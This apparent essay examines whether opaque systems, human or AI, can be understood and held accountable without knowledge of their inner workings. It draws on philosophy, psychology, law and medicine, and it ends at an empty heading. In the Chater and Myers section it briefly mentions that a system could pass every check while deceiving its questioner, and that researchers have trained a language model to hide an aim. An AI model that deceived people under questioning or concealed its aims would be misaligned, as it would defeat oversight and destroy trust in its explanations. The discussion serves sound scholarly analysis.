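# Can a system be understandable and answerable to people when nobody understands its inner workings?

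## Two ways to understand a system, and what it means to answer for one

People depend every day on other people, organisations and machines whose inner workings they do not know. They still expect to learn what such a system does and why, to dispute its decisions, and to find someone who will answer for the harm it causes. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether people can have all this when nobody, not even the maker, knows how the system turns inputs into outputs. The question is old, since it applies to the human brain, but it has become pressing because organisations now use automated systems to help decide about welfare, housing, credit and jobs, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh noted in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program extracts its own rules from data.

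A doctor prescribes a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat, and he asks her why. She replies that his condition raises his risk of a stroke, that the drug lowers it, and that his history suggests little danger of serious bleeding. Another true account of the same event is that certain neurons in her brain fired in a certain order and her hand signed the prescription. Nobody can give that account in any detail, and the patient would gain little from it if they could. Her reply is more useful to him because it lets him look up the drug trials, get another opinion, or ask whether she would have chosen differently if he had once had a bleeding ulcer.

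The doctor's reply may leave out what caused her choice. Suppose a salesman for the manufacturer had bought her lunch the week before, and the lunch tipped her decision. Everything she told the patient might still be correct, and the drug might still be right for him. A causal explanation of a choice describes what brought it about, while a justification gives the considerations in its favour. The doctor gave a justification, and the patient took it for a causal explanation as well. This is usually harmless, but much of the dispute about opaque systems concerns the cases where it does harm.

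### Mechanistic and system-level understanding

Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts of a system produce its outputs and how they do so. System-level understanding means knowing what a system does, for what purpose or reasons, and how its outputs change with its inputs. It does not require knowing the system's inner workings. A driver who knows that the right-hand pedal makes the car go faster has system-level understanding of the car. A mechanic who can trace the pedal's movement through to the engine has mechanistic understanding too.

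The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how people get by with so little mechanistic knowledge. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier essays, he described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what its maker or evolution fitted it to do, so one can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals and works out what it would rationally do next. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits is hopeless, and reading through its program is slow, but an opponent who assumes the machine is trying to win can often guess the move in seconds.

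The physical stance corresponds to mechanistic understanding and the intentional stance to system-level understanding. The design stance can involve either. Someone who knows only what an alarm clock is for understands it at the system level. An engineer who knows which routine in the chess program scores positions and which one searches ahead understands part of the mechanism, even if she has never thought about voltages. Mechanistic understanding can therefore be more or less detailed, and anyone who demands it has to specify how much detail they need.

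Dennett held that if one can reliably predict a system from the intentional stance, then it has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters. His critics reply that successful prediction does not show that anything inside the machine corresponds to the reasons the observer attributes to it. This objection matters little while the predictions come true, but it matters more when a system breaks down or meets untested conditions, because the design and intentional stances both assume that the system is working as it should. If an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner cannot find the fault just by knowing what the clock is for, and has to open the case.

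### How a system can be opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot follow its steps from input to output. Cobbe and colleagues draw on three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished, using John Danaher's names for them. Opacity is intentional when an organisation conceals its methods to protect commercial interests, and illiterate when the reader lacks the technical training to understand them. It is intrinsic when the mathematics of a trained model matches no human way of reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

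Cobbe and colleagues add unwitting opacity to these, where the people who commission, build and run a system don't think to record the facts that an investigator would later need. They also warn that disclosure can create opacity if an organisation hands over too much material or the wrong material, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

Each cause of opacity has its own remedy. A court order can end secrecy, an expert witness can make up for a lay reader's lack of training, and better records can prevent unwitting opacity. Only intrinsic opacity calls for interpretability research, which tries to read a trained model's computations from its internal states. So a complaint about a "black box" may have nothing to do with the limits of science. Cobbe and colleagues mention an automated system in Australia that calculated rental subsidies. Somebody presumably knew how the calculation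 worked, but an applicant could not find out because the system came from an outside supplier and intellectual property rights protected it.

Philosophers of science take the term "epistemic opacity" from Paul Humphreys. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines it as the inability of the decision-maker or responsible agent to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known and desirable output. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person and the deadline. One reader of the essay objected that he did not understand his refrigerator or his telephone either. Schliesser replied that it depends on who is responsible, and another reader suggested asking whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure. For refrigerators they generally can. For large language models, the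 systems behind chatbots, Schliesser thinks that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps as they happen, and doubts that they always could afterwards.

Schliesser does not think this problem is new. A ruler cannot be everywhere, so he sets up a bureaucracy, whose workings he then cannot survey. States have responded for centuries with auditors, specialists and courts. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model is like relying on a human expert in this respect, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why an office reached its decision, but no auditor can map how a language model produced an output. Schliesser welcomed the point but did not rule out that the internal steps of such models might become easier to audit.

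Battistoli's contrast is real but less sharp than it looks. An auditor who visits a government office reads files and questions clerks, and reconstructs a system-level account made of rules, documents and stated reasons without inspecting anyone's brain. The comparison with language models therefore depends on whether the records and testimony available about a model are as good a guide to what happened as a clerk's files and testimony.

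### Answerability

What people can find out about a system is different from what they are entitled to demand of it. To be answerable is to be open to a proper demand for the reasons that justify one's conduct, and to be obliged to respond. The idea owes much to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's own judgements about reasons. Smith (2012) builds on that book in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. On her account, a person is morally responsible for something when it would make sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it, and such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect her judgements about what counts as a reason for what. A person is not answerable for her height, for example, so the question "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a causal explanation.

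Smith was replying to David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Shoemaker holds that there are three kinds of responsibility. On his view, a trait can reflect on someone morally even though she cannot answer for it, and liability to sanctions belongs to a third kind. Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken a specific obligation to others.

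The dispute continues, and Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, describes a field that has not agreed on a question, let alone a theory. But Smith and Shoemaker agree on the part of the idea that matters for opaque systems. Shoemaker, too, takes being answerable to mean being open to assessment for "the reasons one takes to justify one's actions". Neither requires the person to know anything about her brain. Smith does not even require that she consciously weighed her reasons or remembers them, only that she had such reasons and that others can fairly expect her to defend them.

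That last condition is hard to establish for a machine, though easy to grant for a doctor. It is not entirely certain for people either, because they sometimes confabulate, giving sincere but invented accounts of their own reasons. Smith concedes that no experiment has yet convincingly settled whether people's spontaneous moral reactions embody judgements about reasons. If software makes no such judgements, asking it "Why?" is like asking a person to justify their height, however fluent the reply.

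Scanlon has changed his view since 1998, and Smith observes that he no longer ties moral criticism to an implicit demand for justification. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) separates the conditions that make blame and similar reactions appropriate from what he calls substantive responsibility, which includes the conditions under which a person gives consent or takes on an obligation. He also denies that blame, in general, requires control, arguing that people ultimately blame one another, and rightly, for facts about their minds that they never controlled. If he is right, someone's lack of control over the sources of her conduct does not by itself excuse her.

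Substantive responsibility is clearly useful for machines. A firm can take on a duty to answer for a product by selling it, whatever its staff know about how the product works inside. Maximilian Kiener has defended a "strict" answerability under which people owe an answer even for harm they caused without fault.

### Accountability

Accountability requires someone who asks for an account, whereas a person can be answerable in Smith's sense even when nobody is in a position to ask her anything. The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. The relation has since reversed, and citizens now expect rulers to account to them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, found that political use had broadened the term to mean almost any kind of good government, and proposed a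 narrow definition that an observer could check.

On that definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice this usually happens in three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did, and explains and justifies it, especially after a failure. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may lead to anything from a fine to a ruined reputation.

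Bovens holds that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if none are imposed. Otherwise it would merely be supplying information as it pleased. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen can obtain redress without the power to punish anyone. He also argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, since an agency can publish everything it has and still face no forum that scrutinises it. Similarly, a company could release all the internal numbers of a trained model without being accountable to anyone.

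Shoemaker uses "accountability" for a kind of moral responsibility, whereas Bovens describes an institution. Bovens's sense is the useful one for asking whether a hospital, a ministry or a software company is accountable. His definition doesn't mention inner workings, so a surgeon before a medical board can satisfy every element of it without discussing neurons. Inner workings could still matter at one stage, when the forum questions whether the account it has heard is adequate. A forum that cannot tell a true account from a plausible false one can still formally question, judge and punish.

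Cobbe and colleagues apply Bovens's scheme to automated decisions, including his list of political, legal, administrative, professional and social accountability, and argue that the right information depends on who receives it. A regulator may need the test results for a whole population of applicants, while a rejected applicant may need to know which fact about her was wrong.

### Who does the answering

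Calling a system "answerable" can mean two things. It can mean that the system explains itself, as when someone asks a chatbot why it recommended a drug and its reply is supposed to count as its reasons. It can also mean that people answer for the system, as a hospital answers for its equipment. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the other, since a machine that produces excellent explanations may have no owner willing to face a court, and a manufacturer may accept every legal claim over a machine that can't explain itself.

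Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, treats people as the ones who must answer for a system. He explicitly assumes that present machines lack the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires. One reason he gives for wanting explainable AI, which he traces to Aristotle, is that a responsible agent must know what she is doing, including understanding the instrument she uses. A judge who lengthens a sentence on the advice of a program whose workings she cannot explain is in that sense acting in ignorance.

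Coeckelbergh's other reason concerns the person affected by the decision, who may rightly ask the judge "Why?". On his view, a technical explanation of the program matters because the judge needs it to answer, so the program only has to be transparent enough for her to do that. He points out that people do not normally give one another complete causal chains, but select what the other person wants and needs to know. The weakest part of his argument is that he does not say how to establish that a program is transparent enough. A judge might sincerely pass on a tidy explanation that has little to do with how the program reached its score.

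Cobbe and colleagues approach the same reading from law and engineering. They draw on English administrative law, under which judges review an official's decision as a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. They argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, for example in an organisation's purpose for using it or in a mistaken design assumption, and that an explanation of the model alone will miss them. They want organisations to keep records at every stage, from commissioning and the choice of training data to the consequences. They also doubt that the public should have to understand and evaluate the models that make decisions about them. Their case is strong for faults that leave traces in an organisation's conduct, but weaker for faults in the model itself that don't show up in the organisation's records.

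### Three theses and five questions

Three positions emerge from this literature, each of which makes a claim that actual cases can support or undermine.

The non-necessity thesis: people can hold someone accountable for what a system does without understanding its inner workings.

According to the answerability-first thesis, the core requirement is that someone can properly demand reasons and get them, and understanding the system's inner workings is only one way to meet it.

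The inspection thesis: for some systems, nobody can trust any answer without inner understanding.

Every account that a doctor, minister or judge has given to a forum is evidence for the non-necessity thesis. The thesis would fail for a particular kind of system if a forum did everything Bovens describes and still could not tell a good account from a bad one. The answerability-first thesis is more ambitious because it ranks what people want from a system. It fits Coeckelbergh's view closely, and it implies that a perfect map of a machine's internals would be worth little if nobody had to explain the machine's decisions to the people they affect.

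Schliesser offers some of the best support for the inspection thesis. Engineers learn from disasters by reverse engineering, which means reconstructing a hidden structure from its visible effects, and airliners carry flight recorders to make this possible. When a language model contributes to a failure, investigators may establish which output caused the damage without being confident about which instructions or internal states produced that output, so they learn less from the error. Schliesser sees no equivalent of the flight recorder for these models. That is a little too strong because, as one of his readers remarked, some models write out intermediate reasoning that often shows why they did something odd, though nothing guarantees that it will. The aviation example also counts against the inspection thesis, because engineers can act responsibly on incomplete understanding. Schliesser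 quotes George Smith, a philosopher who worked as a specialist in turbine failures, who says that engineers have sufficient reason to guard against a possible cause of a crash if they cannot rule it out.

The theses conflict less than their advocates sometimes suppose. The answerability-first and inspection theses would both be true if inner understanding were just a means to a trustworthy answer but, for some systems, the only means that works. The non-necessity thesis conflicts with the inspection thesis only over systems for which outside checks fail. Five questions help to identify those systems.

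1. Who must answer, and to whom?
2. What counts as an answer?
3. What evidence does the answer rest on?
4. How would someone catch a false answer?
5. What would knowledge of the inner workings add?

The questions are easy to answer for the doctor and her patient. She must answer to him and, if he complains, to her hospital, her professional body and perhaps a court. Her answer consists of medical reasons for preferring this drug in his case, based on his records and published trials, which other doctors can read. If she misstated his risk of bleeding, a colleague with the same file could show it. If the salesman's lunch influenced her, a register of payments to doctors or a sudden change in her prescribing might reveal it. A scan of her brain would not currently add anything a medical board could use.

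## Human decision-makers, whose brains nobody can inspect

A judge who refuses bail is a harder case than the doctor. She must answer to the defendant, the prosecution and sometimes a court of appeal, and she does so by giving her reasons in court: the charge is serious, the defendant has missed hearings before, and she did not believe the friend who offered to house him. Court records support the first two reasons. The third rests on her impression of a witness, which appeal courts rarely overturn because they did not see the witness themselves. If the friend's accent put her off without her noticing, the file will not show it. A researcher might find a pattern by comparing several years of her rulings, but nobody could find it by examining her brain.

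People accept this from judges. Some philosophers conclude that they should accept the same from machines that help to decide bail, parole or credit.

### The double-standard argument

The best-known case for that conclusion comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They do not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Nobody can inspect the process by which a human official reaches a decision, and the official's own account of it is often wrong.
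2. People still accept an official's stated reasons as an adequate explanation, even when the stakes are high, and they are right to do so.
3. Automated decision tools can supply explanations of the same kind.
4. The standard of transparency should depend on how much is at stake in a decision, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

Anyone who accepts stated reasons from officials but insists on seeing the inner workings of machines is therefore applying a double standard.

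The stated reasons in premise 2 are the everyday reasons of Dennett's intentional stance, such as the doctor's reasons for choosing a blood thinner. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form as private ones, with more at stake and stricter rules about which reasons count. Technical detail can make an explanation worse, because the person who needs the explanation cannot use the detail.

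For premise 3 they use four styles of explanation that Reuben Binns and colleagues had illustrated with a car insurer. A driver who misses the cheapest rate might learn which factors counted for and against her, how many drivers like her qualified, what happened to a similar customer in the past, or that she would have qualified if she had done at most a tenth of her driving at night. Lists of weighted factors resemble the remarks a judge makes when passing sentence. A separate program can produce these lists by sending the model many queries and recording how its output changes, so nobody needs to examine the model's inner workings.

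Zerilli and colleagues criticize a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords, which called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, which learn their own methods from data. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule would keep the most accurate tools out of medicine, law and finance, where the human experts cannot fully explain themselves either.

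They also defend premise 4 against the objection that machines are special. One algorithm's decisions may affect millions of people, but so may a supreme court's, and in both cases the higher stakes call for closer scrutiny. They suggest regular performance reviews for high-stakes decisions and a certificate of competence for trivial ones, whether a person or a machine decides. Another objection is that nobody can fine or disgrace a machine. They reply that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. This reply overlooks the firm that builds and sells the machine, which has motives of its own and can face consequences from a forum of the kind Bovens describes.

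They would make an exception if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators could then reasonably hold the machines to a stricter standard to get the best out of them.

The first two premises are in tension. The more often officials misreport their reasons, the less obvious it is that people are right to accept those reasons, and one could conclude that courts should demand more of judges rather than less of machines. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Ellen Langer in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies. If people are this easily satisfied, their acceptance of an explanation is poor evidence that it is adequate.

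### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour or opinions and then asked them about the change. In one, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, although the researchers had their earlier answers on record. A control group remembered its earlier opinions correctly.

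In most of the studies that measured both behaviour and self-reports, the manipulation changed what people did but had no detectable effect on what they reported about their feelings or motives. Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators for the correlations between reports and behaviour. Only three could still supply them, and all of those correlations were close to zero.

PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts their most famous demonstration, which took place in a shopping centre. Passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position.

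Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour usually do not observe its causes, but apply a general theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour, much as an outsider would. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is both prominent and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the judge's account of the witness, because she could sincerely leave out the influence of an accent, which she would not think of as a reason.

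Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the related experiments used the wrong statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that people who think the stocking study discredits introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. This argument has some merit, because a shopper who praises the fabric may be correctly describing what she likes about the stockings, even though the fabric cannot explain why she preferred them to an identical pair.

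In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but in three of the trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead. Different people had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose, according to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, and some pairs of faces looked far more alike than others. People reported the switch in only 13 per cent of the manipulated trials. In most of the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

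The basic result has held up well in other experiments, including some on computer screens and some with voices, tastes and smells. University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence* describes a repetition in which people of Asian descent judged white faces, with similar results. It also describes a pre-election survey in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers, and many respondents then defended policies they had just rejected. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that people who had been given the face they had not chosen tended to prefer it later.

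The meaning of this result is less certain. A group at Tübingen and Zurich suspected that many participants notice the switch but say nothing, perhaps out of politeness or indifference. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), they tested 64 people in two experiments, one with colour photographs and one with faces. The computer switched the picture in 8 of 30 trials and showed it for five seconds before participants had to speak. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards revealed the deception and asked which pictures had been wrong. Participants identified many switches they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported the switch.

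This is good evidence that earlier experimenters overestimated how many people missed the switches. It does not show that everyone noticed, since a pupil can react to something the person never consciously registers, and only 11 people in the first experiment supplied pupil data on switches they did not report. It also does not help the person who asked for reasons, because the answer was false whether the participant noticed the switch and insincerely explained the choice anyway or missed it and confabulated.

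*This is the person you selected* (2014), a study of eyewitnesses, opens with a real criminal case in which something similar appears to have happened. The defendant was charged after a miscommunication at an identification procedure, and the mistake came to light only on appeal two years later, when the defence solicitor reviewed the tapes. The experimenters caught their participants' errors in much the same way, by checking a record of the original choice or comparing many people under different conditions, rather than by listening more carefully to anyone's reasons.

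Most of these participants were shoppers and volunteers with little at stake, so the results may exaggerate how badly a trained official would do. But Zerilli and colleagues cite a legal review that concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, despite their efforts to be impartial. A modest version of premise 1 therefore looks secure, namely that officials often cannot tell what influenced them, especially when they would not regard the influence as a reason.

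### What a good justification can do

A defender of premise 2 can reply that a stated reason may be worth having even if it did not cause the decision. The doctor's case for the blood thinner was sound even if the salesman's lunch had influenced her. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make a similar argument about algorithms in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on "justifiability", by which they mean an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

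The reply works well when others can check that the decision is correct, but less well against a complaint of unequal treatment. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of her foreign name and then points to a real gap in her experience. The gap may justify the rejection, but she still has a grievance if he interviewed other people with the same gap. Her grievance is about what caused the decision, so a justification doesn't resolve it. She can investigate the cause without access to the recruiter's brain, but she needs the other applications or an experiment in which identical applications go out under different names.

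### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People often misdescribe themselves, yet others find them much easier to understand than machines. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner offered an explanation in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). In each of three experiments, roughly 400 online respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half the respondents first had to explain the process in detail, a task that usually makes people realise how little they know.

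| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Respondents who had not tried to explain anything claimed to understand the human much better than the algorithm. Explaining lowered both ratings, but it lowered the rating for the human more. The gap between judge and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the gap between recruiter and algorithm narrowed to 0.8.

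Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that others do the same. In a further experiment with 400 respondents, they told some that ordinary people can judge the risk of reoffending easily and well, and others that this is very difficult. Respondents who heard that it was easy had a bigger illusion of understanding the judge. Their ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points once they had to explain her method, compared with 0.48 for the others. What respondents heard made no reliable difference to their illusion about the algorithm. When the researchers instead asked people to think about how they differed from a radiologist, the illusion about the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36.

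These experiments help to explain why a double standard feels natural, but they do not show that it is unjustified, because a demand can be reasonable even when people make it for poor psychological reasons. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that people may trust a judge or a doctor because she has completed years of competitive training, and that an algorithm with a solid record could earn trust in the same way. Bonezzi and colleagues warn against stricter transparency rules for machines that are inscrutable "yet more accurate" than people, but, as Young observes, somebody has to establish the accuracy first. Imagining oneself in another person's place is also less foolish than the word "illusion" suggests, because even though it is a poor way to learn how a radiologist reads a scan, it is a fairly good way to guess what she would never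 do.

### Questioning as a test

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, co-wrote the 2013 paper on choice blindness. In a 2026 article for Warwick Business School, he and the geneticist Simon Myers argued that people cope with one another by testing what they hear rather than believing it. They propose treating AI systems the same way, an approach they call interactive explainability.

This probing consists of five kinds of check, which a user could apply to a chatbot that has recommended a blood thinner. The user can change an assumption, for instance by adding that the patient once had a bleeding ulcer, and see whether the advice changes. He can ask the system to justify what it said. He can compare its answers to related questions, and watch whether it stays coherent over a long conversation. He can also cross-examine it about contradictions between what it said yesterday and what it says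 today. Chater and Myers want users to keep doing this for as long as they use the system, whereas developers have mostly confined such probing to safety tests before release.

The proposal improves on the double-standard argument because it involves testing stated reasons instead of simply accepting them. This can catch false answers, but how well it does so depends on the kind of test. Asking for justification, checking for consistency and cross-examining expose contradictions, but they do not expose a mistaken explanation that is consistent. A shopper who said she chose a pair of stockings for its fabric could have kept defending that explanation under questioning. To refute her, an experimenter would have to move the pair to the other end of the table and see whether other shoppers still preferred it.

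A tester can ask a system what it would say if the patient had an ulcer, but the system's prediction about itself may be wrong. A more direct test is to give it the case again in a fresh conversation, with the ulcer included, and see what it says. This is often impossible with people, since a judge cannot forget a case and hear it again with one fact altered. With software, a tester can easily repeat the test thousands of times, so in this respect it is easier to check whether machines do what they say they would do than whether people do.

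Chater and Myers acknowledge an important difference between people and language models. People share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and a body, so one person can reasonably take another's justification as some evidence of the reasoning behind it. That inference is much less secure for a language model, because its explanation may have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer. They respond that people confabulate too, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. But the evidence from humans shows that people often miss the real cause of their decisions. It doesn't show that their explanations are worthless, and it can't establish how often a language model's explanations are right.

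Chater and Myers also give a more serious warning that a sufficiently capable system, human or artificial, could pass every check and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that a system that converses coherently might be trying to deceive its questioner. To study this danger, researchers have trained a language model to conceal an aim. Chater and Myers accept that work on internal mechanisms still matters a great deal for the safety of powerful systems, for debugging and for science. Their claim that interaction matters most is about everyday trust, and is compatible with the inspection thesis for systems that might deceive.

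### Hill's objection: familiar and unfamiliar opacity

The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but he disputes premise 4, the step from equal transparency to equal standards. He argues that the standards should depend on what the hidden processes are liable to do. In people, these processes evolved slowly in similar environments, so they are stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. In AI systems, they change quickly and vary with the data and goals that developers choose.

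Hill takes his main example from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who write about the dangers of advanced AI. They fear that a machine might carry out its instructions in some bizarre way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however little anyone knows about her brain. If the fear is justified, a machine's ability to produce plausible reasons makes matters worse, because the reasons would conceal an alarming process. Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. People have learned to recognise the ways in which other people are racist, but an algorithm may produce new forms of racism that are harder to detect.

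Hill rejects the charge of a double standard because he applies the same test to people and AI systems, and it demands more of AI systems. If a new kind of human appeared, as varied and fast-changing as AI systems and possibly as indifferent to human concerns, he thinks nobody should entrust decisions to them on the basis of their stated reasons. The case for a stricter standard for AI might disappear if AI systems were as uniform and well studied as people.

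A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could reply that "safe" is too kind a word for humans, given their long record of massacres and corrupt courts. But Hill only needs the comparison to favour humans, and part of his point is that institutions have had centuries to learn what human officials get wrong. The defender could also reply that variety among AI systems in general does not make any particular system unpredictable. If thousands of courts ran one unchanged program, its decisions would be more uniform than those of their judges. This reply holds as long as the program stays the same, but the program's record may be a poor guide to its next version.

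The best reply to Hill's objection is that it justifies closer scrutiny without showing that the scrutiny must reach the inner workings. Large trials, limited use at first and a public record of errors also make a system more familiar. Zerilli and colleagues could accept all these measures under premise 4 by treating an unknown risk of disaster as part of the stakes. Hill's objection still holds where tests cannot reproduce the conditions that matter. A patient who assumes that a new doctor will behave decently in an emergency nobody has rehearsed relies on a great deal of knowledge about people in general. He has no comparable knowledge about a new kind of machine. In such cases, some grasp of how the machine works may be the only substitute.

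### Two arguments for a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, attack the double-standard argument in two other places. They begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A program on the aircraft adjusted the angle of the nose, relying heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed and sent a false reading, the program pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That description is accurate but almost useless, because it leaves out that one broken sensor could bring down the aircraft, a fault an engineer could have fixed.

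This is a counterexample to premise 2, that stated reasons are enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that stated reasons can also fall short for people when something goes wrong. If a man shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, the disorder explains his behaviour, and it would be a mistake to say he wanted to insult people. They give two reasons for still holding machines to a higher standard. Engineers can often examine a program's design, while nobody can yet trace a person's intentions to the wiring of her brain. People also choose how to design their programs, which makes them more responsible for what the programs do. These points create a presumption in favour of greater transparency for machines, though serious enough drawbacks could override it.

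A defender can reply that Zerilli and colleagues were discussing what officials owe to the people they judge, not how to investigate a plane crash. The reply is fair, but the questions of why a decision was made and what needs repair often arise together. If a bail program misreads a defendant's date of birth, he has a strong interest in learning about the fault as well as the reasons for the decision. The argument for a duty to disclose design explanations is strongest for conventional software, whose design engineers can read. It gives less guidance about large neural networks, since designers cannot disclose an explanation that does not exist. The point about responsibility applies to both kinds of system, but it supports a duty to test products and add a second sensor at least as much as a duty to explain them.

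Their other argument concerns premise 3, that machines can supply the ordinary kind of reasons. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in photographs from 1,200 input values. It may rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two further terms. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. Knowing that the network would have output "dog" if a certain pixel had been blue may not help anyone predict its output for the next photograph. Since Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it yields reliable predictions, Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance does not apply. They call such a system a proper black box. A simpler model might give an approximate reason in plain language, but nobody could verify that it matches what the network computed.

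The example depends heavily on the inputs being pixels. The car insurer's model uses age, mileage and night driving, which the driver already understands. No matter how strange the model's internal arithmetic is, she can learn that driving less at night would have got her the cheaper rate, and she can check this by applying again with different figures. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for decisions based on a short list of facts than for those based on images or sound.

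It is not obvious that people can explain how they recognise dogs any better than the network can. Nisbett and Wilson noted that it would be absurd to ask someone how far she relied on converging lines when judging depth, because perception goes on almost entirely outside awareness. Someone who explains that she saw four legs and a tail is probably offering a theory about how people recognise dogs. The theory is useful because it correctly predicts that she will have trouble with a dog behind a fence. There may be no such theory for the network, and Günther and Kasirzadeh recommend explaining its design instead. But in their own example, the design explanation is the formula with the seventh power in it, which nobody can use even though everyone can read it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network would learn more by testing it on several thousand new photographs.

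## Medicines and diagnostic software that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long relied on testing in place of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited these drugs to argue that hospitals may also rely on diagnostic software that nobody can explain, provided it has passed proper testing.

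London thinks people are wrong to expect a doctor to explain a treatment the way a structural engineer explains a bridge, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge, while knowledge of disease is patchy and plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers halted a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because those who took the supplements got more cancer and died more often.

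A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without any theory of how. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so a large difference between the groups is very unlikely to have another cause. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, they should care more about whether a method works than about why. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand means missing disease that the other tool would have found. London wrote in an earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals routinely overrate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underrate statistical methods.

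London's conclusion is close to that of the double-standard argument, but he bases it on test results rather than on whether anyone's stated reasons are adequate. He wants regulators to approve a program only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. He also wants developers to test it on varied groups of patients and compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. These later checks matter more for software than for aspirin, because a program's inputs depend on each hospital's scanners, staff and patients, while a tablet is the same everywhere.

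### When an opaque process deserves trust

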